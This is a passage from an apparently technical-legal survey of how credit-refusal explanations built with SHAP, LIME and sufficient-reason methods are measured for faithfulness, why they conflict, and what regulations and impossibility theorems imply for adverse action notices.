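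To find the mistake, the lender would have to take one applicant, change only her credit utilisation, and see whether the model's score changes. Most measures of faithfulness use some version of this test. Looking at more applicants from the same population would not reveal the mistake, because people who pay late also tend to use up their credit limits.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find an input for which it is wrong. They prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model or region of inputs, and ask whether that is enough for the purpose. The legal texts do not specify how faithful the explanation in a refusal letter must be.

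### Three measures applied to one applicant

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests whether an attribution predicts how the score responds to changes in the input. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, slightly adapted, it is

INFD = E [ ( φ · c − [ f(x) − f(x − c) ] )² ]

Here x is the applicant's data, c is a change that the tester subtracts from x, and φ is the list of shares. The product φ · c is the predicted fall in the score, based on the shares, and the inner bracket is the actual fall. E is the average over all the changes tried, and lower infidelity is better.

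An explanation's infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. The four-factor applicant's score is f = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I, where H is a short credit history, U high utilisation, D delinquency and I inquiries. Her Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and the drops from removing one factor at a time are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. If the tester removes single factors, the drops have an infidelity of zero by construction. The Shapley values are off by 2 for history and for utilisation, which gives an infidelity of 2. If the tester removes all four factors at once, the score falls by 9.5. The Shapley values add up to exactly that, so their infidelity is zero, while the drops add up to 13.5, which gives an infidelity of 16.

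DeYoung and colleagues introduced two other measures in 2020, for explanations that pick out passages of a text. These measures need only a set of named features, without shares, so they also suit a refusal letter. For a set R of named factors,

COMP(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

SUFF(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness, COMP, is how far the score falls when the tester removes the named factors. A large fall is good, because it means that the score depended on them. Sufficiency, SUFF, is how far the score falls when the tester removes everything else. Here a small fall is good, because it means that the named factors can support the score on their own. DeYoung and colleagues removed words and used the model's probability. For the applicant, removing a factor means setting it to 0, its value in the reference profile, and the score is on the log-odds scale. (Converting it to a probability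 would change the sizes but not the rankings.)

| Factors named in the letter | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and D, or U and D | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| H and I, or U and I | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| D and I | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| H and U | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

A letter that names history and delinquency ranks higher on comprehensiveness than one that names delinquency and inquiries, because removing the short history also cancels the effect of high utilisation. It ranks lower on sufficiency, because a short history adds nothing without high utilisation. The letter based on Shapley values names delinquency and inquiries, which is the best of the six possible pairs by sufficiency and the fifth best by comprehensiveness. These two factors alone give a score of 5.5, below the refusal threshold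 of 6, so no pair is enough to explain the refusal on its own.

The conflict does not depend on an unusual model either. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four inputs and three competing explanations of one output, and each of the three measures ranks a different explanation as the most faithful. In their model, as in a sensible credit model, adding a problem never lowers the score.

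### What a list of reasons claims

Shanklin and colleagues think such conflicts arise because a list of reasons is ambiguous. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on these factors, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these factors were enough to support the refusal, which sufficiency tests. One of these claims can be true of a model while the other is false.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in a framework that breaks each one into a set of comparisons, a test and a way of combining the results. Comprehensiveness compares the applicant with a copy of her without the named factors, and its test is how far the score falls. This is a single comparison, so there are no results to combine. Another measure, prediction gap on important features (PGI), adds random noise to the features with the largest shares, records how far the score moves in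 either direction, and averages over many draws. A third, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of features and checks whether groups with larger total shares cause larger falls.

The intended use of an explanation has to justify each choice made in measuring its faithfulness. For adverse action notices, one analysis examines the Wells Fargo procedure in light of the notice's form, the rules on its content and the purposes of disclosure. It proves that naming the factors with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. This version replaces groups of factors with the values from a reference profile, then correlates the resulting falls in the score with the fraction of the named factors in each group. The bank's procedure therefore has a standard of faithfulness built into it, although its designers presented it as a way of dividing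 up a score.

The legal setting supports only one part of that standard, a reference profile close to the approval threshold. It does not determine how to rank factors that act jointly. Shanklin and colleagues leave the test and the use of a correlation for later work, so they have not shown that the law justifies the whole standard.

The framework covers only measures that look at a fixed model's outputs. It does not try to settle whether an explanation must match the model's internal computation to be faithful. Within that scope, it is useful to auditors, who can demand that a lender state what its letters claim before anyone tests them. Otherwise, the lender could try several measures and report the one on which its letters do best, which Regulation B does not prohibit.

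### Applicants who could not exist

All these measures need the model's score for altered inputs, which can describe impossible people. Hybrid profiles have the same problem when the lender does not group related features. For example, a credit file might count mortgage payments that were at least 30, 60 and 90 days late. If a tester sets only the 30-day count to zero for a borrower who has been 90 days late, the altered file describes someone who was 90 days late but never 30 days late, and no such borrower appears in the training data.

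This can distort a measure in two ways. The model was never trained on such cases, so its score may jump arbitrarily and make the 30-day count look important. Or the score may hardly move because the other two counts carry nearly the same information, which makes late payments look unimportant even if they caused the refusal.

A refusal letter is about a real person, so it seems wrong for the ranking of the reasons it gives to depend on the model's scores for borrowers who could not exist. An engineer looking for faults could reasonably argue that those scores still matter, because they are facts about the model and faithfulness concerns the model.

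Testers can reduce the problem by changing related features together, as the Wells Fargo procedure does, or by taking replacement values from real applicants. They can also retrain the model without the feature, but that produces a different model, and the lender must explain the one it used. Alternatively, they can compare the applicant only with other real people.

### Tests of commercial tools on refused applicants

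Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tried both approaches in a study with FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation. They trained credit models on records from a large credit bureau for 2009 to 2017 and drew a sample of 3,000 applicants whose estimated probability of default was above 10%. Five companies used their own tools to name four features behind each refusal, and Blattner and Spiess added four versions of open-source tools. They had published an earlier version of the study in April 2022, so the tools they tested are now several years old.

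In the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers looked for another real applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model refused that person too. If it approved many of these neighbours, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how much the estimated probability of default fell. For comparison, they ran both tests on four features chosen at random.

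| Source of the four features | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in default probability, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in default probability, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest adverse values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

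For the complex models, which used hundreds of features, SHAP did far better than LIME, and LIME did little better than chance. How a tool sorted its output also mattered a great deal. Some tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values regardless of sign, so their lists could include features that had helped the applicant. With those tools, the share of approved neighbours was as high as 24%. A lender could compute the right values and still send out the wrong reasons because of how the tool sorted them.

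For the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the nearest-neighbour test, but changing the features named by LIME lowered the estimated risk by more. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME may do well here because it relies on a linear approximation, which suits a simple model.

The nearest-neighbour test avoids impossible applicants, but it can't distinguish a reason from a feature that is only correlated with it. In the earlier example of the misleading surrogate, 200 people use more than 90% of their credit limit, and the model refuses 190 of them. If a tool wrongly named high utilisation as the reason, about 5% of neighbours would therefore be approved, which is close to the best results in the study. The perturbation test would reveal the error, because changing utilisation would not move the score. Blattner and Spiess also checked whether the named features moved the score more than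 the features most closely correlated with them. The SHAP tools that ranked by adverse values passed this check on every complex model, and the LIME tools passed in 56% of cases.

Even the best tool's four features explained only part of a typical refusal. Improving those features led the complex models to approve 15% of the applicants. The researchers attribute this partly to the number of features, since each has little effect when there are hundreds, and partly to applicants whose risk was far above the threshold.

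The study gives good evidence that some tools are much better than others, but not that any of them finds the true principal reasons. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers could only compare the tools with one another and with random or correlated features. They also tested only the tools' output, not the letter wording based on it, because the credit bureau had required them to mask some feature descriptions and few of the companies offered to produce that wording.

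### When the measures themselves are unreliable

A lender could choose a tool by running several on its own model and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the American bank Capital One tested whether this would work. They trained neural networks and linear models on public tabular data sets, then explained the outputs with three attribution methods, each with four ways of choosing the reference values. They ranked the explanations with PGI and two other measures.

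Ablation alters features in their supposed order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of sets of explanations and ranks a set highly if it resembles the rest. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance is a weak basis for judging faithfulness, because if most of the explanations are bad, a bad set will probably rank highest.

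The first test of the measures used synthetic data and a simple model whose correct explanations were known. A growing share of these explanations was shuffled among the cases, so that more cases had an explanation belonging to another. A sound measure's score should worsen steadily as this share grows, but only ablation's did. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until half the explanations were in the wrong place, and PGI did not fall steadily.

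This result partly limits the argument of Shanklin and colleagues. An explanation that belongs to a different case is less faithful on any sensible reading of what it claims, so a measure that doesn't detect the swap is a poor one. Measures sometimes conflict because they test different claims, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, and sometimes because a measure is poor. A lender can detect a poor measure by testing it on a model with known reasons before relying on it.

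On the real data sets, the three measures agreed little about which explanations were best. PGI's results also changed with its settings. On a data set of spam and ordinary emails, the best reference depended on how many of the top features the tester chose to alter. With up to 11, the best explanations used members of the opposite class as the reference. With 12 to 41, the best reference was a sample of the training data, and above 41 it was the median of each feature. There is no theory for choosing the right number. With one type of random noise, PGI also ranked random explanations above those that used the median.

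Barr and colleagues did not study refusal letters, and they compared only three measures. But *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found similar conflicts between two faithfulness measures for a very different type of explanation, the kind that language models write in words. On one set of questions, the two measures gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, about as often as two coin tosses would. A lender that reports a single faithfulness score therefore shows little unless it also says how it chose the measure and its settings.

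### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored types of methods directly against the Act's requirements. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation leaves out features that mattered and whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing them against the published literature.

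A legal expert among the researchers decided which properties each provision of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a desirable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For each provision, they first exclude methods of the wrong type, such as those that describe only the whole model when the provision concerns a single decision. They then take weighted averages within three categories (robustness, faithfulness and complexity) and average the three results. The table applies their ratings and formula to Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Anchors method produces short if-then rules, and RuleSHAP combines such rules with Shapley values.

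| Method | Robustness | Faithfulness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist of methods. SHAP scores well above LIME, which is consistent with the FinRegLab results for complex models. The list of required properties also gives lawyers and engineers something specific to discuss. Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only in comparison with those of the other methods in the study.

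A method also gets the same faithfulness rating whatever model it explains and whatever reference profile the lender chooses, although both can change the reasons in a letter. SHAP's perfect rating applies to exact Shapley values, which don't establish whether the two factors in a letter meet either of DeYoung's tests. Because the ratings are averaged, a method's strength on one criterion can offset its failure on another. Anchors has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory under Article 86, but it still comes second because its rules are short. A court that considered stability mandatory would presumably not accept short rules as a substitute.

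The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the leading methods for each category stayed the same. They did not vary the ratings, which are probably less certain than the weights. No rating of SHAP can show whether an employer has explained how a recruiter used the model's ranking, which Article 86 also requires.

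## Conflicting explanations of the same decision

Suppose a lender asks two analysts why its model, f = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I, refused the four-factor applicant. Both analysts have the same model and the same facts about her, and both compute baseline Shapley values correctly. They may still give different reasons, because the method leaves several choices to the analyst.

### Whom to compare the applicant with

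One analyst compares the applicant with an approved customer who has none of the four problems. This gives the same values as before, and a two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries. The other analyst uses an approved customer who has a short credit history, like the applicant. This customer also scores 0, because a short history adds nothing without high utilisation. Since both people have short histories, history's share is zero, and utilisation adds the full 4 in every order. The notice then lists utilisation and delinquency.

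| Approved customer used as reference | Short history (H) | High utilisation (U) | Delinquency (D) | Inquiries (I) | Two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four problems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | D and I |
| Short history only | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | U and D |
| High utilisation only | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | H and D |

Each row adds up to 9.5 and all three customers have the same score, so neither the arithmetic nor the customers' creditworthiness is a reason to prefer one notice. The second analyst could argue that it is fairer to compare a newcomer to credit with other newcomers. But then the applicant never learns that a longer history would also have got her the loan.

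Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit records to test how much the choice of approved applicants for comparison matters. They picked approved applicants near the cutoff either at random or by their similarity to the refused applicant in the features the model's trees used. Switching methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

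In one extreme case, the applicant had a recent, serious delinquency and used 53% of her credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of its members had a delinquency. Compared with that group, her delinquency ranked first among the reasons, and her credit use counted slightly in her favour. In the group chosen for similarity, everyone had a delinquency and average credit use was 27%, so her credit use ranked first, with almost twice as much weight as her delinquency.

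Both groups are near the approval threshold, so the advice of Shanklin and colleagues to pick a reference near it doesn't decide between them. The first example method in the commentary to Regulation B is closer to using the random group. A lender that preferred to compare applicants with similar customers would have to show that its results were "substantially similar", which is hard if the leading reason changes for a third of applicants.

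### Features that carry the same information

SHAP often fills in absent features with values from a whole population instead of one profile. The analyst then has to decide whether to draw those values independently of the known features or according to their correlations with them.

The earlier lender's model considers only late payments. A refusal scores 1 and an approval scores 0. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have late payments, 200 have high utilisation, and 190 have both. An applicant with both problems is refused. The table shows the average score when the analyst knows only some of her features.

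| Features known | Others filled in independently | Others filled in according to correlations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Late payments | 1 | 1 |
| High utilisation | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, late payments raise the average from 0.20 to 1 whether they are added first or second, so their Shapley value is 0.8 and utilisation gets zero. With correlated filling, high utilisation alone raises the average to 0.95, because 190 of the 200 people who have it also paid late. Utilisation adds 0.75 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.375, midway between the two. That is nearly half of the 0.8 total, although the model never used utilisation. Late payments get the other 0.425.

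*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) summarises a long debate about this choice. Some researchers object that the independence assumption produces inaccurate Shapley values when features depend on each other. Others reply that one version describes the model and the other describes the data, and that neither is always right. For an adverse action notice, the wording of Regulation B supports independent filling, since a creditor must name factors it "actually considered or scored". The drawback is that the program scores impossible applicants. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might prefer correlated filling. If the unused feature were the applicant's sex, a large share for it would be a sign that other inputs were acting as proxies for sex.

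The explanation also depends on whether log-odds or probabilities are averaged. Suppose the missing features could make the log-odds of default either 0 or 4, with equal probability. The average log-odds is 2, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that averaging the two probabilities of default and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

Correlated features can cause problems that independent filling does not solve. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a combination of tree ensembles and a neural network on 32,581 loan applications. A record of previous default ranked 16th of 17 features by SHAP, although it was one of the strongest predictors in a logistic regression on the same data. They attribute the low ranking to the opaque model's reliance on the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects past defaults. A notice that omitted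 the defaults could describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

### The width of the neighbourhood and the random sample

LIME's reasons for the four-factor applicant depend on the width σ of the neighbourhood. With all 16 combinations scored, history and utilisation each get the coefficient

4 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

As σ shrinks, the coefficient shared by history and utilisation rises above the 2.5 for inquiries at a width of about 1.40 and above the 3 for delinquency at about 0.95. Between these widths, delinquency ranks first, and history and utilisation tie for second. At very large widths, their coefficient approaches their Shapley value of 2. At very small widths, it approaches 4, the drop in score when only one of them changes. Changing σ therefore moves LIME's result between two different definitions of a reason.

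A program can score every combination of four features, but 40 features have more than a trillion combinations. Programs therefore score a random sample, so a second run on the same applicant gives slightly different numbers. Patel measured this variation with a random forest that predicts from 12 census features whether someone earns more than $50,000. He explained its predictions for 120 people several times with both LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses sampling. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP.

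Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using six sets of bands. In all six tests, the share that KernelSHAP gave to age changed by more than it usually varies between runs. With LIME, this happened in only two tests, so in the other four an analyst could not have distinguished the effect of the banding from chance. The order of the features hardly changed, which suggests that sampling seldom alters a short list of reasons unless two features are nearly tied.

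Sampling is the easiest source of conflict to deal with, because a larger sample reduces the variation. Fixing the random number generator's starting point makes the result repeatable, but it also repeats any error from the first run.

### How often explanations conflict in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave the problem its usual name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One described a loan refusal for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. Almost all the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared which features ranked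 highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision.

The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top k features that two explanations share:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The two analysts' notices list "delinquency, inquiries" and "utilisation, delinquency", so their feature agreement is 1/2 and their rank agreement is 0. Two further measures require a shared feature to have the same sign, and one of them also requires the same position. The last two compare the order of a chosen set of features, one through a rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

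Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Their tabular data covered 4,937 American defendants, with seven features each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks and tree ensembles. For the neural network on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some people, meaning that they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but with only seven features, any two such lists share at least three. Conflicts were generally worse on the credit data, perhaps because there were more features to rank. Conflicts for neural networks were similar to those for logistic regression or worse.

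Little of this disagreement is due to chance, because the researchers used samples large enough for the explanations to stabilise. Much more of it is probably due to differences in what the methods measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a conflict is informative only if both methods use the same reference, treatment of absent features and distribution of altered inputs. By that standard, the rate at which the study found common tools to conflict does not show how often one of them is wrong.

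In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations of the neural network's output and said which they would rely on when the two differed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts in which it appeared. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

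Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The study's widely quoted finding that 86% lacked a principled method therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. The two who used a measure still had to choose which one, since faithfulness measures also conflict with each other.

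Later work on credit data also found that explanation methods disagree. On the German data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six of its top ten features with several versions of SHAP. Two random lists of ten out of 20 features would share five on average. Pratama and Tseng found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it 11th. These rankings are averaged over many applicants, and the researchers ran SHAP on 100 people and LIME on 50, so they are only indirect evidence about conflicts over a single refusal. Comparable evidence on hiring models is harder to find.

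### When the lender chooses the explanation

An analyst who picks one of several defensible explanations in good faith may do little harm. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider explainers who have a reason to prefer one answer. An applicant refused by a bank may want to contest the decision, so the bank gains from an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so. She can use an explanation to challenge the refusal or improve her application only if it is true. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output, so the bank can choose a convenient explanation from many plausible ones, and no outsider can show that the choice was wrong.

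The bank controls the explanation method, its settings, the exact form of the model and the reference data. In a constructed example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. In another test, on medical data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels. Developers can also build models in ways that make explanations misleading, but even without this, ordinary choices give the bank enough freedom to select among conflicting explanations.

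The four-factor applicant supports the claim that there may be no unique reason for a decision, but not every reason is defensible. A notice naming her income would be false, because the model doesn't use income. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods, and the FinRegLab study found large differences between tools. The experiments by Bordt and colleagues, on small public data sets, show that a lender can choose between explanations, but not how often lenders abuse that choice.

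They conclude that lenders should use interpretable models if the law demands a strong form of explanation. The CJEU has since recognised a right to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which makes the conclusion more pressing for anyone who accepts their argument. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) draw on European discrimination law to reach the milder view that post-hoc methods are often useful, but that nobody should rely on them alone to guarantee fair outcomes.

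### Whether rules or extra explanations would help

A regulator could fix the method and the reference in advance. Tax law does something similar when it prescribes how a business writes off a machine, so that the business cannot pick whichever defensible method suits it each year. The commentary to Regulation B already comes close to this for scorecards, although it does not require either of its two example methods. For opaque models, a rule that required Shapley values and an approved reference would also have to specify how to select the reference customers, fill in absent features, group related features and choose the scale.

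Such a rule would answer a large part of the objection by stopping a lender from choosing an explanation after seeing the refusal, but the lender would still choose the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that gave the same prediction, across 20 data sets, and found that 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. A lender could in principle pick an equally accurate model because its explanations were convenient. But this would be a less attractive way to influence the letters, because the model also determines who gets a loan.

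Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner with access to the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a supervisor looking for discrimination. It does not help applicants, who are legally entitled to the reasons for a decision but usually cannot access the model.

Another proposal is to report several explanations together. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for analysts, does this on credit data and treats agreement between methods as evidence and conflict as a warning. For example, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree models) and LIME both found effects in the same direction for several of the older age groups, while KernelSHAP found almost no effect for those groups. An analyst can run more tests to investigate the conflict, but an applicant would receive a longer and more confusing letter, when the CJEU requires the explanation to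 be concise.

A lender could shorten the letter by listing only the reasons on which all the explanations agree. The explanations based on the three reference customers in the first table agree only on delinquency, but removing the delinquency alone would not get the four-factor applicant the loan. Listing every reason that appears in any notice would name all four factors. Averaging the rankings doesn't solve the problem either. Pratama and Tseng object that the average of two conflicting rankings is a third ranking that neither method supports.

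Agreement between explanations is also limited evidence that they are correct. Different versions of SHAP tend to agree because they compute nearly the same thing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models that makes explanation methods agree more, so matching explanations may reflect how a developer trained the model.

Developers who debug their own models have no such conflict of interest, and Bordt and colleagues do not extend their criticism to them. These developers still face the ambiguity, as the practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues found. But a developer who suspects that the model relies too heavily on utilisation can change that feature, run the model again and discard the explanation if it was wrong. An applicant gets one letter and cannot run the model. A lender may use the same software for debugging and for refusal letters,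 but the software's success in debugging is poor evidence that the letters are reliable.

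## What can be proved about explanations of complex models

An applicant cannot test the reasons in her refusal letter. A mathematical guarantee could make up for this, if one existed for explanations short enough to print. Some theorems rule out certain explanations and others describe explanations that cannot be wrong, but their assumptions limit how much they matter for a refusal letter.

### Explanations much simpler than the model

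Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function g that imitates the model f. To compare the two, Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Suppose that

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the machine running the programs. Then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. If g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so f could not need a longer one.

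The theorem holds for any type of model, however it was trained, but its conclusion is weak because the error may occur for only one input in billions, and that input may describe an applicant who could not exist. A large network may also compute a simple function. If the network with 12,301 parameters refused exactly those applicants with at least two late payments, one sentence would explain it without error. No general method can identify all such networks, because no algorithm can compute K for every function.

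Rao derives a trilemma in which regulators cannot combine unrestricted model capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proof uses worst-case error, so for yes-or-no decisions, a surrogate that misjudges one applicant in a billion counts as equally bad as one that misjudges half of all applicants. A regulator who cares about average error could reasonably call the first surrogate's error negligible.

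The trilemma matters most for duties to explain a whole system. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, may be contradictory unless regulators accept some error. A refusal letter only has to explain one decision, and short explanations can be accurate near one input. If the model's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then every profile within a distance r of the applicant's has a score within L·r of hers. "Your estimated risk is 13%" is therefore a simple and accurate approximation of the model near her profile, but it doesn't tell her why she was refused. So the theorem doesn't rule out a short, accurate letter, but the letter also has to give reasons, and approximating the model closely doesn't guarantee that it will.

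### What an attribution reveals about changing a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a result that applies directly to SHAP. The result concerns attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it has local accuracy, meaning that its shares add up to the whole difference from the reference. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from the reference to the applicant.

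Suppose someone sees only the attribution and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a limited distance from its present value. She might ask whether the score would rise or fall, or whether it would move at all. The theorem states that any test she bases on the attribution satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among models that have the behavior being tested for, and its specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among models that have the contrasting behavior. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no test based on the attribution can beat guessing.

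A model with a single feature shows why. An applicant uses 90% of her credit limit and the reference profile uses 30%. Completeness requires utilisation's share to equal f(90) − f(30), where f is the score and a higher score is worse. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 at 30% to 3 at 90% and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 at 30% to 4 at 75%, then falls, passing 3 at 90%. Both models give utilisation a share of 3. If she pays off a little of her balance, her score improves under model A and gets worse under model B. The general proof similarly leaves the model unchanged within the range of interest and changes it outside that range so that the attribution takes any chosen value.

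| | What the theorem covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Complete and linear attributions, such as SHAP | Plain gradients and LIME |
| Question | How the output responds when a feature moves within a set distance | How much of the gap to the reference a feature accounts for |
| Features | Continuous, or with more than a few values | Yes-or-no factors |
| Reference data | At least some values beyond that distance | Reference values that all lie within it |
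| Models | Classes flexible enough to bend freely, such as moderately large neural networks | Linear models |

Some credit models fall outside these conditions. The Wells Fargo network has constraints that exclude shapes like model B, so the lender knows the direction of each effect without any attribution. But the score could still rise up to 80% utilisation and then stay flat, and the lender couldn't tell from her share that a small repayment would leave her score unchanged. The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps, which the theorem's formal conditions don't allow, but stepped versions of models A and B produce the same problem.

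To test how attributions perform on ordinary trained models, rather than in the worst case the theorem covers, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of them tabular, including one of credit approvals. They moved features by up to 10% of their range and compared the results with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On the tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better. The tests covered only 20 cases per model, but the result agrees with the theorem.

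A letter based on Shapley values can still be true, because Regulation B requires the lender to state which factors counted, not what would happen if the applicant changed them. The theorem is a good argument against treating such a letter as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on many altered inputs. With about 20,000 runs, which a lender can easily do, a tester can detect whether a 5% change in a group of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test raises no false alarms and catches over 90% of real effects, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate.

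*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can avoid the problem. This gives some theoretical support for grouping related features in refusal letters.

Retraining adds a difficulty because equally accurate models can rank two nearly interchangeable features in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be all of faithful, stable and complete. A ranking that is faithful to both models isn't stable, because it must reverse when the lender switches between them. Leaving the pair unranked avoids the reversal but makes the ranking incomplete. The lender can give up stability, since a letter has to be faithful only to the model in use. But a person who reapplies with unchanged data after retraining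 may then receive different reasons.

### Reasons that guarantee the decision

A sufficient reason comes with a logical guarantee. It is a set of the applicant's own values that fixes the decision whatever values the other inputs take, and that no longer does so if any member is removed. In symbols, a set S guarantees her refusal if

for every input z that matches x on S, decision(z) = decision(x)

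A sufficient reason can be read as an if-then rule without exceptions (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023, *Explainability is NOT a Game*). The rules that Anchors produces look similar but may have exceptions.

The table applies this to the four-factor applicant (f = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I, with refusal above 6).

| Factors held at her values | Lowest possible score | Combinations of the other factors that lead to refusal |
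|---|---|---|
| H, U and D | 7 | 2 of 2 |
| H, U and I | 6.5 | 2 of 2 |
| H, D and I, or U, D and I | 5.5 | 1 of 2 |
| H and U | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| H or U, with D | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| H or U, with I | 2.5 | 2 of 4 |
| D and I | 5.5 | 1 of 4 |

The applicant has two sufficient reasons for refusal, one combining short history, high utilisation and delinquency, and the other replacing delinquency with inquiries. Her notice omits history and utilisation, which belong to both reasons, and lists only delinquency and inquiries, which together are not sufficient for refusal. Of the six possible pairs of factors, this one leads to refusal in the fewest combinations of the other two.

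DeYoung's sufficiency measure ranked the same pair best. The two results are compatible because that measure uses the score obtained when the other factors are set to zero, while a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other factors. Regulation B doesn't require the named factors to be sufficient, so the notice may well be lawful.

To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all the applicant's values fixed and try to free them one at a time. If the refusal still holds whatever values the freed inputs take, the program leaves the latest input free; otherwise it fixes that input again. Here it has to keep history and utilisation, plus either delinquency or inquiries, whichever it tries to free second. Both answers are correct, so a lender that reports only one can choose the more convenient one, but it cannot leave out history or utilisation.

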